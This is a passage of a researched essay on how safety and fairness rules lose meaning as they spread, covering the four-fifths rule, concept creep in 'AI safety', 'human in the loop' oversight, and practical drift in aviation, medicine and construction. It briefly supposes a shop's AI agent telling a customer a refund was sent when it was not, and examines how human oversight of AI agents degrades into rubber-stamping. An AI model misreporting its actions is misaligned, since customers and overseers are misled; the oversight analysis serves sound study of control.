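In *AI Needs a Ten Commandments*, L. Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues for deliberate compression on a much larger scale. The Boston Globe first published the article, and the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, republished it. Reif wants the countries that develop AI to agree on a list of absolute limits short enough to memorise. He gives five examples: humans keep ultimate authority over AI, and an AI system must not evade human oversight, deceive, cause harm or exploit the vulnerable.

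Reif accepts that such a list can't replace technical work or regulation. He argues that the public can't easily tell when a model has broken one of its limits, because companies now set them out in long documents that few people read. With a short list, a welder or a schoolteacher could say "that's not allowed" and be understood.

That is plausible for "do not deceive". If a shop's agent tells a customer that it has sent a refund when it hasn't, she can see what went wrong without expert help. It is much less plausible for "do not cause harm". An agent may harm the customer by refusing a doubtful refund or harm the shop by granting it, so two people could both appeal to the rule and disagree about what it required. Reif thinks the details can come later, but the evidence from chains suggests that other people will have supplied their own by then.

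Under the fidelity model, experts should do nearly the opposite. They should spread a complicated idea through channels that can convey all of it, and be wary of other channels. A good channel, such as a long conversation, has room to cover many connected ideas in depth, lets people ask questions, and reaches them when they are willing to change their minds. A heated political argument on social media meets none of these conditions.

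Effective altruists saw the idea of "earning to give" change as it spread. The idea is that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. One supporter set out the argument in a 15-page philosophy paper, and newspapers turned it into headlines telling readers to join Wall Street and save the world. Organisers in the movement responded by putting more effort into conferences and academic writing and less into the mass media.

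One critic of this policy agrees that books and conversations should come first but thinks it is a mistake to stay off social media, because people there will discuss the idea anyway. If its authors are absent, newcomers will meet only other people's versions. Similarly, an expert who explains a safety rule only in workshops won't reach developers who never hear about them. Nor can an expert who refuses to write a one-line version stop a consultant from writing one, and the consultant may not know which condition matters most.

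An expert can keep the full rule and still shorten it before others do, by publishing both versions and asking people to copy the short one exactly. The losses in the chain experiments came from shortening and rewording. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues decided against a design in which the text stayed the same length, partly because workers could have copied it, leaving no distortion to measure. If a thousand developers paste the same sentence into their documentation, they all have the same words, with the qualifiers the expert chose, though they may still disagree about what the words mean.

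## When the words stay and the meaning changes

Even when people copy a rule exactly, its meaning can drift, as it did among the flight attendants who thought they must never call a sterile cockpit. This is hard to notice because the old and new texts match. The "four-fifths rule" began as a threshold that US officials used to decide which employers to investigate. Software later presented it as a definition of discrimination.

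### A rule for deciding where to look

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment. In 1971, the Supreme Court held that the ban could cover a requirement that applied equally to everyone. The employer in the case, Duke Power, had required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to doing the job well, and both disproportionately excluded black workers. Lawyers call this kind of disproportionate effect disparate impact, or adverse impact.

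The four-fifths rule is a quick check for adverse impact. If an employer selects 60% of the men who apply and 40% of the women, the ratio of the two rates is 40/60, or 0.67. That is below four-fifths (0.8), so the employer fails the check.

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to California in 1972 but could find no official reason for the number. According to one account of the meeting, the officials wanted a proper statistical test but knew that the consultants who enforced the guidelines couldn't run one. Some favoured a threshold of 70% and others 90%, so they compromised on 80%. The sterile cockpit rule's 10,000 feet was also a negotiated figure.

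Four federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), had as many as 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to pick out the serious ones. Under the Guidelines, the agencies would "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. The employer then had to validate its selection procedure by showing that it measured something relevant to the job. The agencies explained in a set of questions and answers that the rule "is not intended as a legal definition".

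Raghavan and Kim point out in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the Guidelines also had exceptions. A smaller gap could count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if few people had applied. A recruitment drive could also lower a group's selection rate by attracting more applicants from it.

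Courts have generally refused to treat the four-fifths rule as decisive, so an employer can fail it and still win in court, or pass it and lose. A plaintiff starts by showing that a particular practice caused a disparity, usually with a test of whether chance could explain the gap. The employer can then argue that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory practice that would serve the employer as well.

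### Three invented employers

The following employers show what the ratio can and can't reveal.

| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Result | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 | Fail | Unlikely |
| Retail chain | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,200 of 10,000 (42%) | 0.84 | Pass | Practically impossible |
| Bakery | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0.67 | Fail | Easily |

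The rule works well for the bank. If men and women had the same chance of selection, a gap this large would appear only about once in 200 times, so an investigator has good reason to ask what caused it.

The retail chain passes, although it would have selected 800 more women if it had chosen them at the same rate as men. With so many applicants, chance would typically move the gap by about 0.7 percentage points, and the actual gap is more than 11 times that.

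The bakery fails the rule over a difference of one person. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated adverse impact against men. The bakery could not have passed, because five jobs don't divide evenly between two groups of five applicants, and even the most equal split, three to two, gives a ratio of 0.67.

A test of statistical significance handles these cases better but has the opposite weakness. If 100,000 men and 100,000 women applied to a company that selected 50% of the men and 49% of the women, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance, yet few people would consider it the most urgent case of discrimination. Raghavan and Kim note that courts therefore consider both the size of a gap and whether chance could explain it.

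The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, a firm that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of black applicants fails the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.75. A firm that hires 90% of white applicants and 73% of black applicants passes with 0.81, yet it rejects 27% of black applicants and only 10% of white applicants.

These mistakes matter less when officials use the rule only to decide where to look. An investigator who visits the bakery will soon see that it had only five jobs to fill. She can also pursue the retail chain even though it passed, because under the Guidelines a smaller gap can still count if it is significant. But if officials treat the ratio as the final test, they will find that the bakery discriminated and clear the retail chain.

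### How the screen became a definition

In 2015, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues published *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, a computer science paper that expressed the rule as a formula. It applies to any set of data that records a yes-or-no decision about each person and divides people into a majority and a minority. The data "has disparate impact" if

P(yes | minority) ÷ P(yes | majority) ≤ 0.8

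where P(yes | minority) is the share of the minority who received a yes.

Watkins and Chen trace how the Guidelines became this formula. The Guidelines describe what certain federal agencies will generally regard as evidence. Without the agencies and the word "evidence", a low ratio is itself disparate impact, and the employer has no opportunity to justify its practice. When "selection rate" then becomes "positive outcome rate", the rule covers loans, bail and any other yes-or-no decision.

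The formula also changes the comparison. Officials using the Guidelines compare each race, sex or ethnic group with the group that has the highest rate. The formula allows only two groups and compares the minority with the majority, which may not have the highest rate.

Suppose an employer selects 40% of majority applicants, 60% of applicants from group A and 36% from group B. The Guidelines compare group B with group A, so its ratio is 36/60 = 0.6, which fails. If an analyst compares group B with the majority instead, the ratio is 36/40 = 0.9, which passes. If groups A and B are the same size and the analyst combines them into one minority group, their joint rate is 48% and their ratio to the majority is 1.2, which hides group B's low rate.

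Feldman and colleagues wrote that they used the four-fifths value for "notational convenience only". Watkins and Chen acknowledge this, and accept that it is hard to establish how much the paper caused what happened next.

By February 2022, the threshold was common in fairness toolkits, which are ready-made code for checking whether a model treats groups equally. Six of the seven toolkits that Watkins and Chen examined suggested 80%. The documentation for one, Aequitas, described any disparity between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, and applied that range to other measures too, such as how often a model wrongly flags members of each group. Another toolkit, Audit-AI, described the ratio as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", although the EEOC had said in 1979 that it was not a legal definition. A product for monitoring mortgages also used the threshold, although the US fair-lending regulations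 don't mention it.

The exception was Microsoft's Fairlearn, which suggested no threshold and didn't call its measure "disparate impact". Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, couldn't find one, and used 80% from an IBM toolkit instead. Leaving the threshold out of one toolkit apparently does little good if people can get one from another.

Watkins and Chen cite at least 600,000 toolkit downloads to show how far the problem could reach. But more than half of the downloads they list were of Fairlearn, which did not suggest the threshold. The toolkits that did suggest it had about 284,000 downloads, and nobody knows how many of their users relied on the threshold or mistook it for the law.

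### From checking decisions to making them

Raghavan and Kim describe a change in how people use the ratio. Courts and regulators use it to examine an employer's past decisions and ask whether a practice disadvantaged one group. Developers of hiring software can use the same ratio to choose which model to build. A machine-learning algorithm normally searches for the most accurate model, and the developer adds a condition that the ratio must not fall below four-fifths.

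An auditor learns much less from a pass after that. A good result is at least weak evidence that an employer treats people evenly if the employer has never thought about the ratio. But when a developer has adjusted a model until it passes, the result mostly reflects the adjustment. Watkins and Chen connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

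A hiring model can be unfair even when the ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 1.0. For example, a model could rank men by their work history but pick women at random, selecting 30% of each. The best-qualified women would then have no better chance than the worst-qualified. The women hired would probably perform worse than the men, and an employer who didn't know how the model worked might wrongly conclude that women are worse at the job.

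A more realistic problem arises when software scores each applicant and the employer chooses a cut-off. The employer may be able to find a cut-off that men and women reach at similar rates even though men have most of the top scores. If managers then interview people in order of score, men will still get most of the jobs, but the audit of the cut-off will show no disparity.

Raghavan and Kim report that developers often run several statistical tests on a new model, remove the data that contributes to any gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. Firms describe this as a good-faith effort to prevent discrimination. It can also protect them from lawsuits, because a rejected applicant has trouble even starting a case if the model passes the tests a court would use.

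Checking a model in advance is still a good idea. Psychologists who design employment tests have long calculated the ratio before anyone uses the test, but they weigh it against how well the test predicts performance and can choose a different test if they don't like the result. Developers may also have data that a court lacks on how people turned out, which would let them check whether the model is less accurate for one group. They have little reason to do this if they only have to reach 0.8.

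### The Guidelines in 2026

The US government is now withdrawing the Guidelines that made the rule official. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the Guidelines were still in effect but unconstitutional (*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, 2026). The office objected that they allow for liability based on unequal effects alone, whatever the employer probably intended, which pressures employers to take race into account. It also criticized the validation process, which requires as many as 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of study.

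OPM (2026), the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) describes the remaining steps. The Labor Department's version ends on October 26, 2026. On October 16, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its own version, which probably include the guidance on adverse impact. The EEOC expected to finish in November and for the rule to take effect in January 2027. Until a final rule takes effect, the EEOC's version still applies to private employers.

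These revisions leave the underlying law in place. Disparate impact is part of Title VII, so job applicants can still sue. Fourteen state attorneys general have issued guidance saying it remains enforceable. The Justice Department's opinion states the executive branch's position and is not a court decision.

Software can keep using a guideline's number after the guideline is withdrawn. The National Law Review notes that some audits of AI hiring tools may rely on the four-fifths rule, and that employers may need to check whether their contracts and training materials mention it. A developer could soon be following a threshold that her toolkit calls a legal requirement, even though the federal guideline behind it no longer exists.

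According to the Office of Legal Counsel, an action that looks neutral is still intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, rebuilding a hiring model until its ratio of selection rates for black and white applicants reaches 0.8 could be illegal. Courts may not agree, but a developer who thinks a ratio of 0.8 protects her legally wouldn't know about this risk.

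### Different readings of the same picture

The four-fifths rule changed as it moved from regulators to programmers, who had different training and problems. People in a single field can also disagree about an idea they all use. In the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason developed to explain accidents, each slice is a layer of defence and the holes are its weaknesses. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. The model is popular in hospitals, where the slices might include a pharmacist's check and a nurse's check of the same prescription.

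Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, tested whether people who work on health care quality and safety understand the model in the same way. He recruited volunteers at a conference and through websites, and 85 of them said they were very or quite familiar with the model. They judged 23 statements about what its parts mean, including 11 that matched his own interpretation and 12 that did not.

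On average, they agreed with him on 15.3 of the 23 statements, compared with the 11.5 expected from guessing. They scored lowest on the holes (2.7 out of 5) and the slices (2.4 out of 4), which make up most of the picture, and highest on how to make a system safer (4.1 out of 5).

Perneger scored the answers against his own interpretation, so some of the "wrong" ones may be reasonable alternatives. The survey also took place only once, so it can't show that anyone's understanding had changed. But it does show that people's claims to know a model well are poor evidence that they understand it the way their colleagues do. The higher score on improving safety is reassuring, since people who disagree about what a hole represents may still agree that the hospital needs a second check. The disagreement would matter more if the hospital told staff to "report every hole".

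### How wide should "safety" be?

A word can also gradually come to cover more things. The psychologist Nick Haslam calls this "concept creep" when it happens to ideas about harm. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant a child repeatedly and intentionally mistreating a weaker one. It has since expanded vertically, to milder cases such as a single or unintentional act, and horizontally, to new kinds of cases such as shunning a colleague or harassing someone online.

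In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that "safety" has expanded in both directions in AI. They start from safety science, the engineering tradition behind international standards for machinery and cars. Engineers in that field usually consider a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, property or the environment. They have mainly worried about direct and serious harm, such as burns, broken bones and trauma.

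People who discuss AI safety have expanded the term vertically to include lesser harms to mental wellbeing. They have also expanded it horizontally to include systemic injustice (harm to whole communities through the way institutions work) and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). A chatbot that leaves some users feeling slightly worse and an AI system that might escape human control can therefore both be "safety" problems.

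Fearnley and Habli think much of this shift in meaning is a response to changes in the technology, though they don't say whether it is progress overall. A nuclear plant has clear boundaries, and its engineers know most of the ways it can fail. An AI system can talk to millions of people about anything and adapt to each of them, so it may exploit someone's emotional vulnerability in ways older machines could not. If "safe" had kept its older meaning, a company could truthfully call such a product safe because it had injured nobody.

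A word's meaning can widen for good reason. "Bullying" became more useful when it grew to include online harassment, because schools could recognise a problem that the old definition missed. But a word that covers harms of very different severity gives people less information about any one of them.

The word "safety" may have drifted less than Fearnley and Habli suggest. They compare a definition from safety science with how people talk about AI, and acknowledge that some of the difference is between the two fields. AI researchers who worry about human extinction may never have used "safety" in the engineers' sense. The engineers' definition also changed over time, as it came to include environmental damage.

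A wider meaning can weaken the rules that contain the word. Suppose the retailer requires a safety review before any change to its AI agent, and the reviewer spends ten hours trying to make the agent leak customer records. Over the next year, colleagues reasonably ask her to check for rudeness, unequal treatment of customers and upsetting replies as well. If she still has ten hours and divides them equally, she spends only two and a half on leaks, but the form still says that the change "passed safety review". The wider meaning would have done no harm if the company had given her 40 hours, or put the new checks on separate lines of the form.

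### What "human in the loop" asks of the human

"Safety" has come to demand more, but "human in the loop" can come to demand less. The phrase means that a person takes part in a decision made with the help of a machine. She may understand the case, know the system's weaknesses and have the time and authority to refuse. Or she may click "approve" on whatever appears on her screen. (Security terms can blur in the same way, as when people use "prompt injection" for any trick that makes a model misbehave.)

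Suppose the retailer promises "a human in the loop for every refund". At first the agent handles 40 refunds a day, and a support worker reads each customer's messages before she decides. A year later it handles 1,200 a day. She has 24 seconds for each in an eight-hour day, so the company shows her only the amount and a button. If everyone still thinks she ought to read the messages, this is practical drift. Meaning drift happens when a new manager sees her clicking, learns that this is called having a human in the loop, and designs the next system with only a button.

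Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act contains a demanding version of human oversight. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output and override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice.

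A developer can meet these requirements and still leave the support worker with 24 seconds, which is too little time to read a customer's messages, even for someone who knows about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the law focuses on the developer and on making people aware of the bias, although the bias also depends on how a system is designed and where people use it.

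Ben Green raised a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies make things worse because officials can justify a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. Green wants agencies to show first that an algorithm is appropriate and to produce evidence that people can oversee it. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

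A European Commission study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), supports his doubts. In its experiment, 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias when the advice came from the fair system. In this experiment, improving the system helped more than having a person check it. The result may not apply to every kind of mistake, since bias across many decisions is harder to see in a single case than a $9,000 refund for a pair of socks.

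People who approve fewer of an AI agent's actions may still be supervising it just as much. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they had switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

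Watching an agent and interrupting it when necessary may be better supervision than clicking "yes" a hundred times. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in people trusting its agent, and the number of interruptions doesn't show whether users stopped the actions that mattered. Watching also works only when a person can step in before the damage is done. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but a retailer may never recover a refund sent to a thief.

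### Telling harmful drift from a useful extension

We can judge a new meaning by finding a case where it leads people to act differently than the old one would, and checking how that affects the harm the rule was meant to prevent. The drift is harmful if that harm becomes more likely and nobody responsible decided to accept the risk. It is a useful extension if people prevent the original harm as well as before and also gain something worth the extra effort or expense.

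The retail chain is such a case for the four-fifths rule. An investigator who knew the full Guidelines could pursue it, but a developer with a toolkit would see a passing result and move on, leaving 800 women without an explanation. The retailer could test "human in the loop" by adding a few obviously fraudulent refunds to the support worker's queue. If the worker approves them, the phrase no longer describes a safeguard. The company could test "safety" by checking whether its reviewers find as many leaks as they did before the review grew.

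Using this test requires knowing why the rule exists, so it is of little use to someone who knows only the short version. It also can't settle disagreements about which harms deserve attention. An engineer and a researcher who worries about human extinction could agree on how the meaning of "safety" has changed and still disagree about whether the change was good.

A change in meaning can also mislead outsiders even when it works well inside a company. If experienced staff supervise refunds by watching for unusual patterns, they may catch more fraud than a person who approves each one. But a customer who reads "a human reviews every refund" will think someone looks at hers, so the company should describe what its staff do. Fairlearn similarly called the four-fifths ratio a "selection rate ratio", which describes what a developer has calculated without suggesting that she has settled a legal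 question.

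## When people endorse a rule and do something else

The support worker with 24 seconds for each refund may approve refunds without reading the customer's messages and still think that reading them is a good rule. So the third premise of the argument for short rules, that practitioners will apply them, can be false even when practitioners know the rules and agree with them.

### Three accounts of practical drift

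The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. The booster's design assumed that gas would not damage the rings, but engineers had found damaged ones after several earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and approved the next launch. They came to expect such damage and judged the next case by that lower standard. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

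Vaughan did not think the engineers and managers were knowingly breaking rules. They did the analyses and held the reviews that NASA's procedures required, but the amount of damage they considered acceptable changed.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described in his 1997 article *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* how managers push for lower costs while workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the work towards a boundary beyond which accidents happen. People notice an overspent budget or an exhausting shift at once, but they may not notice this boundary until they cross it.

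The boundary is especially hard to see when several safeguards protect against the same hazard. A nurse might skip her check of a prescription because the pharmacist has already checked it, while the pharmacist hurries because the nurse will check it again. Neither sees any harm from the shortcut as long as the other is careful. Rasmussen thought a safety campaign could push work back from the boundary, but only while it kept up the pressure.

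Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, introduced the term "practical drift" in *Friendly Fire* (2000) to describe how separate groups' routines move away from the rules they share. The planners of a large operation write rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends on the others. On most days the units hardly affect one another, so each adapts the rules to its own work while assuming that the others still follow the written ones. When the units suddenly do depend on one another, their routines no longer fit together.

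| | Vaughan | Rasmussen | Snook |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves | The level of danger people accept | The way people work | Each group's local routine |
| Why it moves | Warnings pass without a disaster | Pressure to save money and effort | The written rules suit local work badly |
| Do people know they have departed from a rule? | Usually not | Often | Perhaps in their own group, but not in others |
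| Evidence to look for | Warnings that people examined and accepted | Shortcuts that increase with workload or cost-cutting | Groups whose routines have moved apart |

The accounts suggest different remedies. A reminder of the rule would not have helped NASA's engineers, who believed they were complying, and it won't give the support worker more time. If Vaughan is right, someone should compare current practice with the original limit instead of with last year's practice. Rasmussen's model implies that a company has to reduce the pressure or make the boundary easier to see. Snook's account suggests that groups should tell each other about their shortcuts.

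These theories are easy to apply too freely. Vaughan and Snook each began with a disaster and worked backwards, and Rasmussen's article presents a model but does not test it. An investigator with enough records could probably find departures from procedure before any accident, and just as many before an uneventful day. A gap between a rule and practice also shows drift only if practice was once closer to the rule. Otherwise, people may never have adopted the rule.

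### The helicopters over northern Iraq

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The United States and its allies had patrolled a no-fly zone there since the 1991 Gulf War. The sky was clear, and an Air Force radar plane was flying overhead to keep track of the aircraft in the area.

The accident developed in five steps:

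1. The written rules said that fighters should search the zone by radar before other allied aircraft entered. The Army helicopters often went in earlier because of the work they had to do, and did so that day. The fighter pilots expected to be the first to arrive and did not know that the helicopters were already there.
2. Aircraft were meant to change to a different radio frequency inside the zone. The helicopter crews stayed on the one for aircraft on their way to it, as they usually did, and the radar plane's controllers let them.
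3. The helicopters' transponders, which identify an aircraft electronically, sent the code for flights outside the zone. The Army crews apparently didn't know that they needed another code inside it. The fighters' electronic checks failed to establish that the helicopters were friendly.
4. One controller on the radar plane had been handling the helicopters and another was responsible for the fighters. When the fighter pilots reported unknown aircraft, nobody told them that these might be American.
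5. The fighter pilots flew past for a look and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. Each pilot fired a missile.

The first two steps fit Snook's theory well. Entering early and staying on one frequency made sense to the Army crews, and such habits had caused no disaster for about three years. But the fighter pilots relied on the written rule, under which any aircraft already in the zone was suspicious.

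If nobody ever told the Army crews about the second transponder code, however, their practice could not have drifted from the rule, because the rule never reached them. In the last step, the pilots misidentified what they saw, although their belief that no friendly aircraft could be there must have made that mistake easier. A single case can establish the order of events, but not how often similar habits lead to an accident.

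### Doctors and the Ottawa ankle rules

Most people who hurt an ankle have not broken it, so an X-ray of every ankle wastes time and money. The Ottawa ankle rules tell doctors when to order one. The patient must have pain around the bony bumps on either side of the ankle. She must also either feel tenderness when the doctor presses the back edge or tip of one of those bones, or have been unable to put weight on the foot both just after the injury and in the emergency department. (A similar rule covers the middle of the foot.)

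*Does a Clinical Decision Rule Guide Physician Decision-Making?* (Brehaut, Wigton and colleagues, 2006) reports that many emergency doctors say these rules govern their decisions. In a 2005 survey of Canadian emergency doctors by Brehaut's group, about 90% said they used the rules always or most of the time when the rules applied, but only about 42% said they based the decision to order an X-ray mainly on them. About 31% correctly recalled the rules' components.

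Most of these doctors may still have been following the rule, since a doctor can look up a rule that she can't recite. She might also get much of the benefit by remembering to press on the bones and ask the patient to walk, even if she doesn't remember exactly where to press. The doctors in the coronary care study remembered which findings mattered long after they had forgotten the probabilities.

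Many doctors who said they used the rule evidently didn't mean that it decided whether they ordered an X-ray. The survey measured what doctors said and remembered, not which ankles they X-rayed, so it can't show whether patients were worse off. It also can't show drift, because it didn't measure how the same doctors used the rules when they first learned them. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors follow the rules should compare X-ray orders with patients' findings instead of asking the doctors.

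### Landing when the rule requires another try

Airlines have the records to make that comparison. An approach to a runway is unstable if, below a set height, the aircraft is too fast, descending too steeply, off its path or not ready to land. Most airlines then require a go-around, in which the pilots stop descending, climb away and try again.

Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, estimate that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews abandon only about 3% of those. At the upper figure, a million approaches would include 40,000 unstable ones, and crews would continue towards a landing on about 38,800 of them.

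Pilots who land from unstable approaches do not generally reject the policy against doing so. Blajev and Curtis report a survey in which 2,340 airline pilots rated their agreement with their company's policy on a six-point scale. Pilots who had recently flown go-arounds and made no unstable landings gave an average of 4.78. Those who had recently landed from unstable approaches and flown no go-arounds gave an average of 4.37, which is nearly as high.

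Pilots can agree with a policy in general and still think it doesn't fit the approach they are flying. In a survey, pilots who recalled landing from an unstable approach rated the danger at about 2.4 out of six, while those who recalled a go-around rated it above four. Pilots also seemed to find the policy's criteria unrealistic in everyday flying.

Pilots rarely faced bad consequences for breaking the rule. Those who recalled an unstable landing mostly described it as normal, and few had been criticized by their company. This resembles Vaughan's account, in which each uneventful departure from a rule makes the next one look safer. Many of the pilots still thought afterwards that they should have decided differently. Blajev and Curtis also found that managers were mostly disengaged from the problem, though that part of the analysis used only 128 managers' answers.

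In the survey, pilots who had experienced both outcomes were randomly assigned to recall either a go-around or a landing, so the two groups should have contained similar people. But the events they recalled differed. Pilots reported wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, in 20% of the recalled go-arounds and 13% of the recalled landings, and poor visibility of the runway in 19% and 10%. Pilots who remember going around may also remember the danger as greater than it seemed at the time. The design therefore can't show that poor awareness of risk caused pilots to continue.

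The policy is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Crews report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. If that rate held, perfect compliance would add about 3,900 such events per million approaches. Some unstable approaches carry very little risk, and in those cases going around may be more dangerous than landing.

Blajev and Curtis cite an analysis of 16 years of runway excursions, in which aircraft run off the runway. According to the analysis, going around could have prevented 83% of them. But just over half of the landing excursions followed a stable approach and went wrong only during the landing. A rule that applies only to unstable approaches would not have prevented those, however well pilots followed it.

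A few airlines that tracked compliance told the Foundation privately that their rates were usually 3% to 5% and had been for a long time, although a couple claimed nearly 100%. In 76 accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997, crews began a go-around in only 17%. These figures don't show that most pilots once followed the policy and then stopped, so this may be a rule that never took hold at most airlines rather than a case of practical drift. The two exceptions, if their claims are true, suggest that the rule could take hold.

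The Foundation responded by proposing new criteria and testing them before adopting them. Blajev and Curtis also want airlines to install automatic alerts, set targets for compliance and follow up each unstable landing without punishing the crew. If the new criteria leave out low-risk approaches, the gap between the rule and practice will shrink even if pilots fly as before. Whether that would be a sensible revision or the normalisation of deviance depends on whether those approaches really are safe.

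### "Zero harm"

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised manufacturers on quality, told managers in *Out of the Crisis* to get rid of slogans and posters that urge workers to achieve zero defects. A poster reading "do it right the first time" doesn't help a machinist whose materials arrive the wrong size. He estimated that about 94% of problems come from the system, which only management can change, and thought that urging workers to fix these problems makes them frustrated and mistrustful.

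That estimate came from his own experience, so it can't establish how much harm slogans do. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because a poster can't help a worker prevent an injury if he has no control over its cause.

"Zero harm" is a safety slogan of the same kind, and many large British construction firms have used a version of it. In *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry*, Sherratt (2014) noted that such programmes may inspire some workers and put off others, who think zero is impossible in a dangerous industry.

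Sherratt and Dainty (2017), in *UK construction safety*, compared four years of accident records with the safety approaches of major contractors. Working on a project with a zero-accident policy appeared to make a serious accident or death slightly more likely. They advised treating this finding with caution, but thought it supported firms that were dropping such policies.

Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety in Construction* (2020), a critique by an accident-investigation consultancy, compares nine firms that had a zero policy with 11 that did not. The firms with the policy had four deaths and 214 major injuries, while those without it had no deaths and 135 major injuries. This came to about seven serious accidents per billion pounds of turnover for firms with the policy and six for those without.

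Chance could easily produce a gap that size. The rates imply turnover of roughly £31 billion for the zero group and £22.5 billion for the others. If deaths were equally likely per pound of turnover, all four deaths would fall in the zero group about one time in nine. For all serious accidents, a gap as large as seven to six in either direction would appear about one time in six, even if accidents happened independently. Turnover is also a crude measure of danger, since a firm that digs tunnels can earn as much as one that fits out offices.

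Neucom mainly objects that Sherratt and Dainty classified the firms from their websites and couldn't know what happened on site. Neucom believes that three of the four deaths occurred at one contractor, Laing O'Rourke, and that this firm belongs in the other group because it had not really put zero harm into practice. The objection about websites is fair, but moving the firm is not, because if a company counts as committed to zero only when it manages safety well, the policy can never be shown to fail. The original comparison at least measured what happens at firms that adopt the slogan.

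The goal of zero also appears to have succeeded in Sweden, where road deaths have fallen by about half since 2000 under a policy called Vision Zero, according to OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety. This before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the policy's effect from improvements in cars and emergency medicine over the same period. Sweden also rebuilt roads, for instance by putting barriers between opposing lanes. Barriers prevent head-on crashes even if drivers don't know about Vision Zero, so this approach is close to what Deming recommended.

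We can't conclude from the British study that the slogan causes accidents, or from the Swedish figures that it prevents them. A zero target might still help if it leads managers to spend money on reducing hazards, though it gives a worker on a scaffold no instructions.

### Filling in the card

Before starting a task, a worker fills in a short form called a "Take 5" card, which includes questions such as whether he has the right equipment. He lists the hazards, confirms that he has dealt with them, signs the form and hands it in. Unlike the surgical checklist, the same card can be used for almost any task.

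Havinga and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Cut the Cards?*, trace one ancestor of the safety card to mines in Quebec. By the 1960s, supervisors there visited each pair of workers, checked the workplace and talked about a safety topic. The supervisor filled in a card and left it with the workers, and senior managers signed it on their own visits. By the late 1990s, firms in many industries had workers fill in forms themselves, and the forms went by more than thirty names. Havinga and colleagues admit that the evidence for this history is thin. If they are right, a conversation about safety had become paperwork, though some of the old names survived.

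Researchers tested the card on a large construction project in Australia by alternating periods in which managers enforced it, made it optional or banned it. They watched and interviewed workers in each period. They found no evidence that the card improved planning, made workers more careful, taught them about hazards or helped managers control risks.

Some workers nevertheless believed in the card. Havinga and colleagues describe a "Not for Me" effect, in which people think the card is helpful, but for somebody else or at another time. An experienced electrician might support the card because it helps apprentices, while an apprentice might think it is for dangerous jobs. Everyone could then endorse the card without using it to think about the task.

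The company has its own reasons to keep collecting cards, since signed forms reassure managers and may deflect blame after an accident. The drift is hard to detect because the forms come back complete whether or not anyone looked for hazards. Ontario's hospitals similarly reported near-perfect use of the surgical checklist.

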